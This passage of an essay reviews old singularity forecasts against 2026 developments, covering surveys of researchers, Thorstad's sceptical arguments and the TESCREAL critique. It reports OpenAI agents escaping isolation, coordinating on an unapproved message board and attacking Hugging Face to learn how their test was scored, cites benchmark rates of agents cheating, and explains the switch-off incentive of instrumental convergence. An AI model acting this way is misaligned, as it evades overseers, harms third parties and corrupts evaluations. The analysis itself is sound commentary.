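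Yudkowsky gave up the hardware argument long ago. He writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

### The Internet did not wake up

The researchers at Asilomar who doubted that the Internet would become a mind by itself were right. Goertzel had expected this within a couple of decades, a period that ended about ten years ago. Engineers built Claude and its rivals deliberately. They chose a design for a neural network, collected an enormous amount of text, and had computers adjust billions of numbers until the network predicted the text well. They then trained it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The Internet's main contribution was to supply much of the text.

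Vinge also thought it "very likely" that improving people would be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested connecting computers to the brain and letting people and programs enter chess tournaments as teams. People now work with very capable programs, but the programs have improved far more than people have.

The nearest thing to an unplanned network appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The coordination surprised OpenAI, but the company had trained and started the agents itself.

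The incident bears more directly on Vinge's claim that confining superhuman machines is impractical. Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. OpenAI's agents got out without that speed advantage, although they stopped when the company shut them down.

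### Are smarter minds more ethical?

On 3 December 1996 Yudkowsky assured the Extropians that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". But the night before, he had admitted that he could not disprove the idea of Powers "not bound by ethics". He thought whether ethics bound a Power would depend on how far it could redesign itself and how its "pleasure centers" fitted into its mind. He still believed that any Power smart enough to seriously threaten humanity would be bound by the meaning of life, though he called this "just my professional opinion".

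There are no Powers to observe, but today's models offer a weak test of whether better conduct comes with greater ability. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra is one of the strongest models and cheated least, which could support the optimistic view, but companies train their models not to cheat, so the result may reflect that training rather than anything the model worked out about right and wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clever enough to break in, and they seem to have done it mainly to learn how their test was scored.

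Yudkowsky had also warned against building "Laws of Robotics" into a Power, because they might backfire. Companies now give models similar instructions in plain English. A panel report from AAAI (2025) gives the example of telling a model to choose the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King or Gandhi. The panel remarks that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, but it calls current methods "extremely brittle".

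### The panel's two forecasts

The 2009 panel's concern about misuse has held up. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet misused advances in AI, and they recommended preparing before anyone did. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. These attacks were fast and cheap, whereas the panel had imagined malware that worked slowly and stayed hidden.

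The panel's judgement of the radical outcomes is much harder to assess. If the panel meant that an intelligence explosion had a 5% chance of ever happening, one could happen next year without proving the panel wrong. But the panel was calm partly because researchers in 2009 found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, and few would say so now.

People who run AI companies no longer treat superintelligence as remote. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal shows that they take superintelligence seriously,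 or want others to think they do, but it is not evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen.

An agreement among a few companies may also test Vinge's claim about bans. He thought that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it, because each advance gives such an advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Such an agreement is exposed to the same problem, and it also needs a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

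### How researchers' opinions have moved

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Excluding the ten respondents who worked on AI safety would lower the figure only to about three quarters. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since the 979 people who did not reply may have been less interested in the subject.

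The agreement is also weaker than it looks. In the same survey, 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated, so about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it. Forty-two per cent thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field had defined it as AI that is better at scientific and mathematical research than the best human scientists, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Less than two years later, a system built with those methods helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

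Many respondents did not know the basic arguments. One is "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a machine that designs bridges and one that plays chess will both do better if nobody switches them off. According to Field's summary, 21% of experts "had heard of" the term. But the detailed results suggest that 21% knew it fairly well or very well, while 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it.

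The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. That may help, but concern could come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

AAAI's survey for its March 2025 report drew 475 responses. The panel behind the report included Horvitz, Selman and Tambe, who had all served on the earlier one. The report's chapter on ethics and safety, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, says that after several "winters" AI researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom had done it instead. The chapter adds that recent advances had led to some futuristic thought "no longer being futuristic".

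The members still worried most about nearer problems. When asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation and 59% chose privacy. Their view of reasoning has held up less well. Among those who took the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. The Riemann proof partly supports them because Lean, which checked the argument, is a symbolic system. But Lean only did the checking, and a learned model did much of the work of finding the argument.

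Since then some prominent researchers have gone further. Digg (November 2026) reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Both men work for companies that build these systems, so they are well informed but not typical of the field.

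In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a blog post titled *The Singularity Is Far* about Kurzweil's book, though he found Kurzweil "a humane idealist" rather than a fanatic. In November 2026, after a series of AI results in his own field, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". This prediction concerns a theorem rather than a singularity, but his colleagues have been trying to prove that theorem for half a century without success.

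### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad published the most careful recent argument on the sceptical side in May 2024. Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they will then improve themselves so quickly, and for so long, that they become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons:

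| Reason | Thorstad's support for it | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Very few things grow this fast for long | Still fair, though there is now more evidence |
| Good ideas become harder to find | From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold | Not refuted, because effort has grown along with results |
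| One bottleneck can slow everything | If nine tenths of a process becomes instant, the whole is only ten times faster | Strong |
| Physical limits | The parts of the best chips are only about ten atoms across | Strong in the long run |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Chips gained 33 million times as many transistors in fifty years, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent | Weaker than it was |

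The fifth reason relied on measures such as chess and Go ratings, where a linear rise means the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad also invited his opponents to find a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had produced a plausible one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) now offers a possible example, a measure of how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best of 24 human experts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

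At that rate, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. Thorstad argues that we can't assume the rate will last, and ten months of data cover only about three of the ten doublings needed. He gives the example of the world's population, which grew faster than exponentially for a long time. In a famous 1960 model, the population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, but it is now a little over eight billion.

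He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He insists that the difficulty lies in the problems, so replacing human researchers with machines cannot remove it. Recent results in mathematics make this less convincing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. Machines can evidently solve problems that had become too hard for people, but faster progress also uses up the solvable problems sooner.

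METR's finding on pretraining loss has a similar weakness as evidence against Thorstad. It shows that results came faster, but his argument is about results per unit of effort. If OpenAI's effort grew more than sevenfold over the same period, good ideas may still have been getting harder to find.

Thorstad's best argument is about bottlenecks. Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging to limit the growth of data centres. A program can't remove these limits by thinking faster, so Thorstad can still reasonably ask for evidence that rapid growth will last. But he went further and wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is very hard to defend after 2026.

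### Does it matter where the goal came from?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a goal. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, examines how AGI became a dominant aim in AI. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace this aim to seven connected movements. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people in the distant future).

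According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, the values behind the goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes survive in the newer movements.

Some of this history is well documented. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, adds that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel co-founded the Singularity Summit, which helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. But Torres also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader who replied guessed 5 to 10% of the adults there, and neither cited a survey. The goal of self-improving machines is also older than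 Torres suggests. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to study them in 1955, more than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

An idea's origins can reveal motives and blind spots. A man who expects a superintelligence to save him from death has a strong reason to want one soon, and perhaps to play down the dangers. People who regard bodily limits as faults to engineer away may not think to ask disabled people whether they agree. It is also reasonable to ask who gains when a few companies raise billions of dollars to build something they say will benefit everyone.

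But none of this can show whether AGI is possible, or what it would do. Judging a claim by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and scientists who reject his politics use correlation every day because it works. Similarly, Lean's check of the Riemann proof did not depend on the beliefs of the people who built Claude.

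Gebru and Torres could reply that the genetic fallacy does not apply because goals are neither true nor false. That is partly right. When people pursue a goal without having argued for it, learning where they got it is a good reason to ask for their argument. But they may have a good one, such as that the goal could help cure diseases, and critics would have to answer it wherever the goal came from.

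In *Against Contractionism*, David Wood objects that the people covered by the TESCREAL label are "by no means a uniform camp", and describes himself as a transhumanist but not a longtermist. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan responds to complaints about the repugnant thought experiments these movements discuss. Brennan points out that ordinary moral philosophy is full of them, because philosophers use extreme cases to find out where their principles fail.

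Torres regards most such distinctions as a "narcissism of small differences". In Torres's main example, Yudkowsky wants to shut down every project trying to build superintelligence, while Gil Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, wants superintelligence as soon as possible. Torres argues that they have nearly the same long-term hopes, since Yudkowsky would also build it once people knew how to give it human values. But their disagreement about what every AI company should do now is not small.

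Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is meant to do everything. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can list everything such a system must handle. The AAAI panel accepts much of the premise, writing that the breadth of AI's abilities makes it "impossible to test them exhaustively", and concludes that the field needs better methods of evaluation. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres would rather have researchers build systems with a clearly defined purpose.
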